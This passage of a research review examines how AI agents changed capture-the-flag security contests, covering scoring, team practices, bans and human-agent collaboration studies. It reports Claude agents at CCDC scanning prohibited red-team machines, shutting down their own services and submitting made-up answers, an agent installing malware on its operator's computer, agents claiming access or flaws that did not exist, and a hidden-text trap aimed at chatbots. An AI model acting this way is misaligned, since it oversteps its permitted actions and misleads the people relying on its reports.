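| Agent that solves the eight ordinary ones | 3,200 points | 800 points |

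The agent solves the same eight challenges in both years, but its score falls from 77% of the winner's to 45% because the two hard challenges rise from 23% of the winner's points to 55%. Once every team has a capable agent, the result depends mostly on the few challenges that agents can't solve.

Dynamic scoring can reverse the order of two teams. Suppose a human team solves hard challenge A but misses two ordinary ones. In the first year, it has 2,860 points and finishes behind the agent. In the second year, the two challenges it missed each have 20 solves and are worth 120 points each. The human team now beats the agent by 1,060 points to 840, although it solved seven challenges and the agent solved eight.

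The rule also lowers the scores of teams that solved a challenge early. If the agent finished all eight ordinary challenges when only two other teams had solved them, it would have 3,680 points, but the same solves would be worth only 800 by the end of the second year's contest. A fast agent can therefore build a large early lead that shrinks as slower teams catch up. Something similar may have happened at Codegate, but confirming this would require a full record of the solves.

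An agent can therefore solve most of the challenges and still place low under dynamic scoring. The list of challenges it solved is more useful than its rank for judging what it can do. The rank is a better guide to whether it can do anything its rivals can't.

### Agents inside the leading teams

Hack The Box reported in August 2026 that 17 of the top 25 teams at its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had a designated agent account, as did 33 of the top 100 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Agent accounts were therefore more common among the top 25 than among the next 75 teams, where only 16 had one. Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't show agents caused the top teams' success. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner.

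Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active. They made up 2.7% of registered accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. These figures probably understate the role of AI, because a player can ask a model for help and then submit the flag from a personal account.

Teams also became faster, with the median solve moving from 26 hours into the contest in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from 2 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 15 in 2026. AI may well explain much of this improvement, but the challenges, the entrants and their preparation also changed, and Hack The Box can't separate the causes.

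Its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 offers a clearer comparison, where human-only teams and teams with AI attempted the same 36 challenges. Teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams across the whole field, and 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best team with AI solved 32, though the best teams with AI were still three to four times as fast.

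This pattern makes sense if AI mostly helps with challenges that strong players can already solve, because it would then help weak teams get flags they would otherwise have missed and strong teams get the same flags sooner. But the teams chose whether to use AI, so they may also have differed in skill. The result is also more than a year old, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence that the best human team would still win.

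*Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Hack The Box's conclusion that AI is most valuable when people who understand the problem direct it. The company sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The data is consistent with the conclusion but doesn't test it. Testing it would require giving the same agents to people with different skill levels.

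### DEF CON 2026

The DEF CON qualifier in May 2026 allowed AI and asked teams to declare how they used it. A Brazilian team with about 73 participants declared a policy called "HumanLedAi", meaning people led the work. It solved 20 challenges and came 28th of 686 teams, according to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026).

The label "human-led" covers very different kinds of help from agents. On one challenge, the players had made a wrong assumption about what the hidden message would look like. When they ran out of ideas, they gave the search to agents, which tried many combinations without success. The players had done most of the technical work correctly, and learned what they had missed only from another team's published solution. On another challenge, a player had the key idea, but two people gave the wrong date for a calculation. The team got the flag only after a third person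 asked an agent to work out the date.

The final in August was a three-day attack-defence contest. Blue Water won with 578,103 points, ahead of 0x4b52 with 454,797 and SuperDiceCodeLovers with 425,686. Blue Water's members came from six teams, including BunkyoWesterns, the winners at Codegate.

Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team, reports that one challenge used a programming language made of bird emoji and another used a custom computer architecture. Such designs keep both people and models from relying on what they already know about standard systems. A player also built a service to handle a new rule that let teams recover some of the points they lost to stolen flags.

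The university's account doesn't mention AI. At least one finalist probably used agents, given how common they were among leading teams elsewhere. But the result can't show how much agents contributed, or how an agent would have done alone.

The security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) won a smaller car-hacking contest at the same conference against 83 teams, solving every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours available. It is more explicit about the role of AI, crediting a combination of AI analysis and expert judgement. But the company sells vehicle security and its press release is effectively an advertisement, so its finishing time is better evidence than its explanation for it.

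### Defending a network

In spring 2026, Anthropic returned to CCDC with blue teams made up entirely of Claude agents. A blue team has to keep services running for two days, repair damage and complete business tasks while people try to break in, so it can't score by solving one hard problem and ignoring the rest, as it could in a puzzle contest.

*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), an account from the red team, describes the western regional final in March, where between 30 and 40 agents came 5th of 9 teams. The agents did worse than most student teams at keeping services up and limiting damage from attacks. They completed more business tasks than all the student teams combined, as far as Qweary could tell, but the judges found more than half of their answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete.

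The agents also made two mistakes with serious consequences. After the attackers sent a taunting message, the agents began shutting down their own services, apparently because they believed the attackers had compromised them. They eventually stopped, but recovery took a long time. They also scanned the red team's machines, which the rules prohibit, and the organisers had to intervene. Qweary's account may give these episodes too much weight, because Qweary was one of the attackers and enjoyed them, but the placing is on record.

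Claude had come 6th of 9 in the same regional final a year earlier, so its rank had barely changed even though the models had improved a lot. The opposition had changed too. Anthropic gave each student team $100 of Claude use, while its own team had no such limit, according to Qweary. The Claude team also didn't have to defend a camera, a thermal printer or an industrial control panel, because its set-up couldn't support the physical connections.

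The national final followed in April. *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star, describes a contest between ten student teams that had won regional events and one team of Claude agents. The agents came 7th of 11 with little help from Anthropic's staff. Each student team had eight members, while Anthropic ran up to 32 agents at once.

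The ranking is only a rough comparison between Claude and the students, because two members of the red team, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the Claude team while their colleagues attacked the students. If those two were better or worse than the other attackers, that would have changed Claude's place regardless of its own skill.

Cowen and Anderson also used Claude for their attacks, so agents worked on both sides for much of the contest. One of Cowen's agents broke into a machine while he was out buying lunch. But another attacker, Dan Borges, found an agent installing malicious software on his own computer, apparently to learn what it did. Cowen and Anderson gave their agents narrow tasks and tried to catch serious mistakes, while the opposing Claude team had to catch its own largely without help.

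## What players and organisers report

By spring 2026, many experienced players and organisers had concluded that scoreboards in open online contests no longer showed who was good at security. They mostly date the change to the months around the start of the year, and PicoCTF's records fit that date. They disagree about whether the format can survive. Most of them sell security services, run contests or miss the old ones, which may bias their accounts.

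### The case against the open scoreboard

Kabir (2026) makes the case most fully in *The CTF scene is dead*. Kabir won Australia's largest contest several times, then played for an international team that regularly reached the top 10 of major events until the end of 2025. In Kabir's account, GPT-4 could already solve many medium challenges from a single prompt, but it couldn't solve most hard ones, so the results still depended on people. Claude Opus 4.5, released late in 2025, could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. Teams could then let agents solve many of the challenges in the first hour and focus on the rest themselves.

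Kabir infers that a team's rank now depends heavily on its automation and its spending. Beginners suffer too, because they used to measure their progress by climbing the scoreboard. If automated teams fill the places above them, beginners have a reason to use AI before they have learned the skills it replaces. *Learning-focused CTFs are Facing a Restructure* (exploiting.systems, 2026), by a player who used contests to train new colleagues, makes much the same point. Kabir has no obvious commercial interest but is openly attached to the old format, and some of the essay's claims, such as the rise in cheating, are impressions not supported by figures.

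Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) compares two years of BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco. Its author, who works for a security-testing firm, came fifth in 2025 playing alone. That year only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and at least 25 teams solved each one. The author used Claude Opus 4.6 with occasional steering, and estimates they would have finished about 75th without AI. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, checked the standings on CTFtime, which show the same 16 teams tied for first among 688.

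The BSidesSF account also clarifies Kabir's complaint that contests have become "pay-to-win". At that contest, extra money did more to raise a team's rank than to increase the number of challenges it solved. A subscription costing $100 a month was enough to solve almost every challenge, but not to place in the top 10, because speed separated the tied teams and the leaders had automated the whole process.

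*Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (Debono, 2026) was written for OtterSec, a security company that sponsors and organises contests. Debono charts the gap between the best teams and the rest of the top 10, and reports that it has been shrinking at every level of event. Debono blames the Jeopardy format, in which a team either solves a challenge or doesn't, because once several teams are near the maximum score, little except luck and token budget separates them. The shrinking gap fits this explanation, though easier challenges would have the same effect. OtterSec also develops contest software with the finer-grained scoring that Debono recommends.

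### PicoCTF's six years of records

The best data come from PicoCTF, the contest for students in which Claude placed 297th in 2025. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, work at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs it, and they compared its logs from 2021 to 2026:

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6 to 50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams finishing within 24 hours |
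|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The top 50 teams all solved everything in 2026, so only their finishing times separated them. One team finished in under eight hours.

The median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes, from between 40 and 340 minutes in the previous five years. This figure depends only on the fastest team at each challenge, so a few well-automated teams could have produced it. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) finds that first-solve times on Hack The Box fell by 27% on hard machines and by 67% on the hardest after language models arrived, but it has the same weakness. The PicoCTF table is stronger evidence because it covers dozens of teams.

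Kearns and colleagues consider three other explanations:

- Easier challenges: they say the difficulty was stable, though this is the organisers' own judgement.
- Leaked answers: leaks usually cause a late burst of solves among weaker teams, whereas the 2026 speed-up began as soon as the contest opened.
- A more talented field: they argue that this would have raised everybody's results, but players returning for another year improved less than before.

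The third argument is weak. Before AI tools were widely available, 84% of returning players improved their percentile, compared with 41% of those whose second contest came after 2023. A percentile measures a player against the rest of the field, so an influx of talented newcomers would lower returning players' percentiles. For the same reason, the drop is poor evidence that AI has stopped people learning, a possibility that Kearns and colleagues also raise.

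Kearns and colleagues also report that the average solve rate on hard challenges rose from between 5% and 7% to more than 18%, but the field may have shrunk too. Anthropic reported 10,460 teams in the 2025 contest, while Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 in 2026. If the two counts are comparable, the loss of many weak teams could explain much of the rise, though not why the top teams suddenly became so much faster.

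AI remains the most likely main cause, although the logs don't show which tools people used. Some entrants wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them unchecked. Some also asked the organisers to get the fake flags taken down.

The institute has an interest in these conclusions because it is turning PicoCTF into a teaching platform and plans to award badges for progress through its courses. But it also had good reason not to publicise that its contest could no longer separate the top 50 teams by score.

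### The case that contests still work

Hack The Box, which sells contests and training, argues in *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn’t Dead* (2026) that contests now measure how well people and AI work together. Its main example is an April 2026 contest for the UK financial sector, where the top two teams solved 74 of 76 challenges and one hard challenge went unsolved. Hack The Box presents that challenge as the kind on which a skilled person can still beat autonomous tools, but it shows only that the challenge was hard, because people failed at it too.

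The article also cites AI models' limited progress on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network. That example was soon out of date, because AISI reported the first completions of the range the same month.

The elite finals are better evidence. In April 2026, Include Security reported that agents working alone could not solve most challenges at DEF CON or at hxp, another very hard contest, although they had apparently solved hxp's cryptography challenges the previous December. The autonomous agent's 18th place out of 21 at Codegate in July is consistent with this.

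Kabir accepts that agents still struggle with the hardest finals, but says that very few people play in them and that most finalists must first get through an easier qualifier. If agents can solve most of the qualifier, some of the best people may never reach the challenges that agents can't solve. Some established players still get through. One member of the team that won the DEF CON final in August had come second three years in a row, according to Georgia Tech. But that result doesn't settle the matter, because Kabir is worried about teams that narrowly miss qualifying, and they don't appear in the final standings.

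Another defence of contests is that strong players gain most from agents. Shapira, an active player who researches mobile security at the software company Jamf, thinks skilled teams do because they notice when an agent is stuck and can redirect it. But Debono thinks agents help weak players so much that skill matters little except at the very top.

The NeuroGrid results that Pogorelec reports give some support to both views. AI seemed to help weak teams capture more flags and strong teams solve challenges faster. When many teams solve every challenge, time decides the ranking, so the strong teams' gain may matter more.

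Some players defend agents by comparing them to chess engines. Kabir points out that competitive chess bans engines during play. The comparison therefore supports separate contests better than a single contest where everyone can use agents. *The Death of the CTF* also draws on chess and recommends separate tracks.

### Bans and separate divisions

RITSEC, a university contest held in spring 2026, banned players from using language models to solve challenges and seriously tried to enforce the rule. About 800 teams took part, and the organisers disqualified a little over 100. Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's rankings at the time, 36 entered, and only 8 of those avoided disqualification. The organisers mostly checked teams near the top of the scoreboard, so they probably missed many rule-breakers lower down.

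When a team solved a challenge implausibly fast, the organisers asked how it had done so, but they didn't disqualify anyone for speed alone. Honest teams were usually eager to explain, while many others sent polished text that a model had evidently written. The clearest sign of AI use was an invented flag. A model that can't find the real flag sometimes makes up a plausible one, and a careless player submits it. Most disqualifications were for invented flags.

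About 20 teams appealed, and one succeeded. That suggests the organisers made few mistakes, but they were judging their own decisions. Their best test also catches only people who don't check their agent's output. The organiser in charge of the challenges believes staff at the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai ran two of the banned teams. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and promised new safeguards.

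camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026) tells a similar story about BYUCTF, which also banned AI. The author helps to run that contest. The figure of 65 isn't a count of teams that used AI, because it includes teams that shared flags or registered twice to get around limits on guesses. In most cases the organisers banned a whole team for what one member had done.

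LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans all use of language models but relies on trust, stating that the organisers won't enforce the ban. They rejected milder rules, such as allowing only free models, because free models will improve too. RITSEC's experience suggests that trust alone would not keep agents out of a large online contest, though it may work better at LakeCTF's small on-site final.

Other contests avoided a general ban. UMassCTF's *“Old Fashioned” Division* (2026) announced a separate division for people who want to solve the challenges themselves, noting that some teams had been using agents only to avoid falling behind. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they made little use of AI and gave them their own scoreboard, without prizes so that teams would not be tempted to lie.

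### Traps, hardware and new kinds of scoring

*Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026) describes several attempts to build challenges that agents would find difficult. Apvrille is an antivirus researcher who leads the Ph0wn contest in France, and Cauquil designs challenges for a hardware contest.

For a beginners' challenge, one contest's organisers tested hidden text meant to persuade a chatbot to withhold the answer. It fooled most of the models they tried in winter 2025–26, but they doubted that it would still work by the contest in March and dropped it. Later tests supported that decision, as an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the flag in 20 minutes and one with Sonnet 4.6 found it in 4. When they hid the text more thoroughly, the models never read it, so it had no effect. The RITSEC organisers had considered similar traps and rejected them as useless against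 a competent agent.

False leads worked somewhat better against AI, and at least one participant's machine followed one during the contest. Physical devices worked less well than hoped. About 200 people had to share them, so the organisers supplied simulators to shorten the queues, and players then used their AI tools on the simulators. One team used AI to find an unintended flaw and solved the challenge without understanding it. Old computers with no network connection worked better.

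Cauquil also designed a puzzle for people to solve with AI. Players reported rough solving times of three to four hours for a person alone, 30 to 45 minutes for a model alone, and 15 to 20 minutes for a model with guidance. One player complained that the puzzle was too easy because the model had solved it unaided.

Debono would rather change the scoring than keep AI out. In June 2026, Debono ran a challenge in which teams worked out how a shooting game communicated with its server, then built bots that played against one another. A team's score depended on its results against the others, so there was always room to improve. Debono thinks the ranking reflected each team's effort well, but admits it isn't clear how to do the same for web, cryptography or binary exploitation challenges.

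### Reports that contests have ended

Kabir writes that some of the best contests, "like Plaid CTF, are not running anymore", but offers no evidence that AI was the reason. According to Georgia Tech, the Carnegie Mellon team behind PlaidCTF is part of the group that designed DEF CON's 2026 contest. The group also includes students and alumni of the University of British Columbia, which says the group won a four-year term and had to prepare both the qualifier in May and the final in August (UBC, 2026). That could easily leave no time for another contest.

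Other reports of an ending describe changes. PicoCTF is becoming CyLab Security Academy, but the institute began moving towards year-round teaching in 2020 and is keeping the annual contest. OtterSec has announced a new contest called The Last CTF, planned for Pittsburgh in February 2027. Teams qualify by building a game, and the finalists play one another's games.

### Which challenges agents reportedly couldn't finish

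In early 2026, Include Security asked players from Organizers, a semi-retired top team, what still defeated agents. They named puzzles that depend on guesswork, attacks on symmetric ciphers (which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message), and challenges that require detailed knowledge of poorly documented software. They thought agents struggled with all three because models had few published examples to learn from. At BSidesSF, the agents failed only a few challenges, all of which involved finding public information about a person, place or event.

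Later accounts agree only in part. In May, Apvrille and Cauquil said research puzzles of this kind had still held up well, and in June camel4.dev called them a partial exception to the general trend. In August, Shapira gave a different list, including flaws in the rules of a business process and attacks that need two simultaneous actions. But that list comes from published studies, some of which tested models that were already old.

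Accounts differ most clearly on binary exploitation. Shapira cites an April study in which it was consistently the hardest category. Yet agents had solved difficult examples at BSidesSF, and Kabir says GPT-5.5 could solve some of the hardest on Hack The Box. The study's best model was Claude Opus 4.5, so Kabir's report is probably the better guide to what newer models could do. All of these accounts predate GPT-6 Astra, and agents may now be able to solve some of the challenges that still defeated them then.

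Players with quite different interests describe the same new routine, in which agents make the first attempt and people work on what is left, so practice has almost certainly changed. It is much harder to tell how often the agents succeed, because failed attempts don't appear on scoreboards and players seldom write about them. Suppose 500 teams each run an agent that has a 1% chance of solving a certain challenge in its first few minutes. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) that at least one succeeds. Everyone would then see the challenge solved within minutes, even though almost every attempt had failed. The BSidesSF result is harder to explain this way, since at least 25 teams solved even the least-solved challenge, but nobody has published how many attempts they needed.

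## What people still add when they work with agents

People can steer an agent by choosing its target, supplying information it lacks, noticing dead ends, repairing the test environment, checking its claimed answers, and deciding when an attempt is no longer worth continuing. Skilled people who stepped in at the right moment have solved challenges that an agent had failed to solve alone. But many people in the 2025 contests and trials steered badly, and at one contest an agent working alone outscored all but one of the human teams.

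### Choosing the target and leaving a dead end

In the second half of 2025, Irregular and the cloud-security company Wiz tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten test websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident. They report in *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* that all three models solved the same nine challenges when given one website at a time. Six of these cost less than $1 per success, and the other three cost between $1 and $10.

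On the three more expensive challenges, only 30% to 60% of attempts succeeded. Wiz Research and Irregular count these challenges as solved because an attacker could cheaply try four or five times. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would find the flag about 83% of the time.

The agents did worse when the testers gave them the whole domain hosting the challenges and let them decide where to look. They often found several flags but not all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites, running shallow tests on each, whereas the human tester concentrated on a site once something there looked interesting. The flaws were the same in both tests, so pointing the agent at the right website cut the cost by at least half.

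No agent solved the tenth challenge in any run. The information needed to get in was in public records outside the website, but the agents kept attacking the website itself. A professional tester had solved it by looking outside the website. But the tester had solved all ten challenges in advance to confirm that they were fair, so the human score was bound to be perfect. This check also excluded any challenge that an agent could solve and the tester couldn't.

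Wiz also used an agent to investigate a real break-in at a customer. The investigator gave it three locations that an initial search had found on a server. The agent worked on them for about an hour, making 500 tool calls, without success. The investigator then ran a search nearly six times as large and within about five minutes found the way in.

The five minutes make the investigator look better than they should, because the investigator had just watched the agent rule out the obvious places. The investigator had also helped cause the failure, since the agent treated the three locations as the limits of its search. But it was the investigator who realised that the search had been too narrow, and the agent might have gone on much longer without realising this.

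### A contest with recorded conversations

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) recorded how people used AI during a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, 17 had never entered such a contest, and only 3 counted as experts. The contest had 17 new challenges, most of them slightly harder than usual for a university event.

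The players in the study could use a chat assistant that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and the older Haiku 3.5. The assistant recorded 2,299 messages in 168 conversations with 38 players. One researcher labelled the conversations, and the person who wrote the challenges read a few of them closely. The players also filled in surveys before and after the contest.

Before they started, 80% of players expected to work with the assistant by trial and error. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they usually ran it and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges thought these players were mostly passing text between the model and the computer.

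Players with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for the less experienced. The best players told the assistant what they had already worked out and gave it error messages and other details it didn't have. Weaker players supplied little beyond the challenge text. They also received 91% of the safety refusals, which suggests that many refusals resulted from how they worded their requests.

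Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often limited the teams more than the models' reasoning did. This is plausible, but they measured AI experience by the number of security challenges a player had already solved with AI, which partly reflects the player's skill at such challenges. With only 41 people, it's hard to separate that skill from skill at prompting.

One of the 12 players with no security expertise finished second in that group by using the assistant as a teacher. The player asked it to explain unfamiliar ideas, then used the explanations to decide what task to give it next. The player said the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that this kind of success may not last without the assistant.

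#### The same models without the players

Tang and colleagues also ran the three models in four harnesses, with up to three attempts at each challenge. These are the numbers of challenges solved, out of 17:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

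The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 would have come third.

The players in the study had access to the same models, so this is good evidence that how they used the models held them back. But the agents could also use a computer directly and make a fresh attempt after each failure, so the players' prompts may not have been the main problem. Even with excellent prompts, a team would have lost time copying commands back and forth.

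Without a human player, half of the 12 combinations of model and harness solved three challenges or fewer. The people who built the harnesses still influenced the results. Sonnet 4.5 solved four times as many challenges in the best harness as in the worst. The two stronger harnesses let the model install whatever tools it needed, while the other two restricted it to special or fixed tools.

### Supplying context and repairing the environment

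After the best agent failed five challenges, Tang and colleagues asked its developers to retry them while watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The developers solved two of the five this way, which raised the score to 5,700 points and put it ahead of every human team.

One of the two was a reverse-engineering challenge built around a program with a graphical window. The agent's machine had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and the agent had spent the rest of its budget trying to make it run. A person with experience in reverse engineering stepped in three times:

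- The person told the agent to stop trying to run the program and study its code instead.
- The person supplied a file that a firewall had prevented the agent from downloading.
- Once the agent had confirmed part of its solution, the person told it to examine more of the code.

The agent did nearly all the remaining work. Anyone could have supplied the file, but it takes some knowledge of reverse engineering to see that the program didn't need to run. A machine with a display and the right files would have prevented two of the three problems, so part of the improvement came from repairing the test environment.

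The helpers also had an unusual advantage, because they had built the agent and already knew which challenges it had failed. Some of the gain may have come from trying again. A fairer test would compare the assisted attempts with the same number of new attempts by the agent alone.

### Checking answers and deciding when to stop

Wiz Research and Irregular found that agents reported nonexistent flaws and exaggerated minor findings when there was no flag to confirm success. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes the same problem in a real attack campaign, where the agent regularly claimed access it didn't have. The people behind the campaign had to check whether stolen login details worked, which slowed them down.

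The costs at the university contest show how much money an agent can waste by not giving up on a challenge. With Sonnet 4.5, each agent could spend $3 on its first attempt at a challenge, $5 on its second and $10 on its third, so a challenge it never solved cost $18. The best agent spent $90 of its roughly $95 total on five challenges it failed. The 12 it solved must have cost only about $5 altogether.

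Tang and colleagues' average costs for each category fit this estimate. They also imply that the agent solved all 12 challenges at the first attempt, since the solved challenges in each category cost less than $3 in total. If someone had stopped the agent after one attempt at each challenge, it would have scored the same 4,900 points for about $20.

This rule is obvious only in hindsight, and it would suit newer models poorly because they gain more from larger token budgets. Someone deciding when to stop an agent has to judge whether it is making slow progress or repeating itself, and a fixed limit would stop it in either case.

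People can be bad at stopping too. Some of the weakest players at the contest kept asking the assistant for the whole solution in the same conversation, without telling it anything new. This worked only 13% of the time, about half the success rate of inexperienced users overall. Tang and colleagues compare the habit to playing a slot machine, because each request takes almost no effort and might work.

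### What set successful teams apart

Xi and colleagues studied teams that chose for themselves how much to leave to the model. In the main 2025 contest, teams had ten days to attempt 16 challenges. Of the 75 teams that registered, 38 took part and 22 made valid submissions. These are the average results for the 22:

| | People prompting a model (17 teams) | Autonomous agents (2 teams) | Mixed (3 teams) |
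|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved per team | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Cryptography | 38% | 63% | 60% |
| Web | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| Binary exploitation | 5% | 20% | 27% |

The figure of 2.7 may be slightly too low, since the paper's counts for individual challenges add up to about 3.2 per team. Either way, the teams whose models could run tools themselves solved more. They did particularly well in binary exploitation, where a solver has to run a program many times and adjust to the results, but three of the five challenges in that category went unsolved.

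Reverse-engineering challenges give the best hint that a person adds something to an agent. Mixed teams solved 4 of a possible 9, and autonomous teams solved none of 6. If those four successes had been distributed at random among the 15 possible ones, the mixed teams would have got all four about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence, though it agrees with the rescued reverse-engineering challenge at the university contest.

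Xi and colleagues warn that the teams that built agents probably also had more security experience and put in more work. The averages leave out every team without a valid solve, so they don't show how often each approach failed completely.

Xi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 48 conversations from the teams that prompted a model by hand. In 29, people left almost all the thinking to the model, and these conversations averaged fewer than two rounds. In seven, the person and the model reasoned together, for about ten rounds on average. Two human reviewers agreed with the labels on 12 of 15 conversations. The labels don't measure whether an approach succeeded, and the longer conversations may only reflect more experienced players.

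Xi and colleagues also excluded autonomous runs in which someone had told the agent which weaknesses to exploit. A one-sentence hint like this can contain most of the solution, so the number of times a person intervened is a poor measure of how much they helped.

### Chatbots in 2025 and agents in 2026

Unlike the contests, RAND's first study randomly assigned access to AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people, carried out for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants attempted three simulated multi-step attacks, and half of them could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

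Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the attacks. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

An 18-point gain would be large if real. But if 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, the standard error of the difference between the groups could be as large as √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40), or about 11 points, so an 18-point gap could easily be chance. The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit on easier attacks, but it is much stronger evidence that the chatbots of 2025 couldn't get ordinary users through the harder ones.

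AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it helped them get started, by giving them basic skills or motivation, more than it helped with the later steps. Refusals also got in the way. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. RAND's instructions to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only to work around frozen processes.

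By the later study, the models were newer and could run commands and read the results without a person in between. RAND changed both at once, so its results can't separate their effects. The university contest gives some idea. Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, solved 8 of its 17 challenges when run in Claude Code. That is a good result for a model that had helped RAND's participants so little as a chatbot, although the challenges were different. Haiku 3.5 solved only 3 in the same harness, so access to tools doesn't make up for a weak model.

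RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is probably right, but RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, and a novice might not notice that a process had frozen or know how to respond.

A journalist's experiment supports RAND's conclusion. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a critical flaw, with the help of two free AI models, in a website add-on used by more than 40,000 sites. Otto had no coding experience and needed six hours. The flaw was real, and nobody had planted it. This is only one case, and a reporter who had found nothing would have been less likely to write about it.

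### Where a person's skill matters

The RAND and university studies suggest that people have become the bottleneck, but most of their participants were far from expert, so the results are weak evidence of what a specialist would add. The cases in which people rescued a failing agent suggest that human help still matters, but they mostly involve models from 2025. Wiz Research and Irregular expected better agents to overcome some of the weaknesses they saw, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved AISI's Zero Energy range without help.

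The more recent *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), from the software-security organisation OWASP, compares human-guided and autonomous attacks on live targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needed, but neither eliminated it. Autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, while attacks guided by people could be quieter. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. CTF contests rarely reward stealth, so they may not measure one of the main things an expert can still contribute.

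It's less clear who gains most from an agent. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that in Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest, AI helped experienced teams while less-skilled teams had weaker results. But in Pogorelec's account of the same contest, teams with AI had a smaller advantage among the top 5% than across the whole field.

Much of this disagreement could come from differences in the difficulty of the challenge and the skill of the person. Let p be the chance that the agent would succeed alone. Let g be the chance that a person rescues an attempt that would have failed, and h the chance that the person spoils one that would have succeeded. The chance of success with steering is then

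p × (1 − h) + (1 − p) × g.

Take an invented novice who spoils 20% of good attempts and rescues 2% of bad ones, and an invented expert who spoils 5% and rescues 40%:

| Challenge | Agent alone | With the novice | With the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the agent | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| Moderate | 50% | 41% | 68% |
| Hard for the agent | 10% | 10% | 46% |

The novice holds the agent back on the easy and moderate challenges and makes almost no difference on the hard one. The expert adds nothing on the easy challenge but more than quadruples the success rate on the hard one. A study can therefore correctly find either that people hold agents back or that they help, depending on which challenges and people it includes.

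In this example, the expert helps only when the agent's own chance of success is below about 89%. As agents improve, their chance of success will exceed that level on more challenges, and the expert should leave those to the agent. This seems to have happened with RAND's harder challenges within a year. On the hardest problems, even an expert may rarely rescue an attempt, so steering probably helps most on challenges just beyond what the agent can do alone.

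The values of g and h for real people working with the newest agents are unknown. RAND could estimate them by repeating its randomised trial with agents instead of chatbots and including experienced attackers among the participants. The trial would also need a group of agents working alone to show how often people spoil attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

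## How attempts fail

In the transcripts researchers have read, failing agents usually gathered useful information, then misread it or kept to a plan that wasn't working. Agents seldom fail because they can't use the tools. Most of these transcripts come from older, weaker models. Newer ones repeat themselves less and lose track of their findings less often, but they still run out of budget on long challenges and submit wrong answers.

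### Partial credit on practice machines

If only captured flags count, an agent that stops one step short of the flag scores zero, just like one that never gets started. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark designed to distinguish these failures. It has ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty from a website that offers practice machines. The agent usually has to get into the machine as an ordinary user and then gain full control of it.

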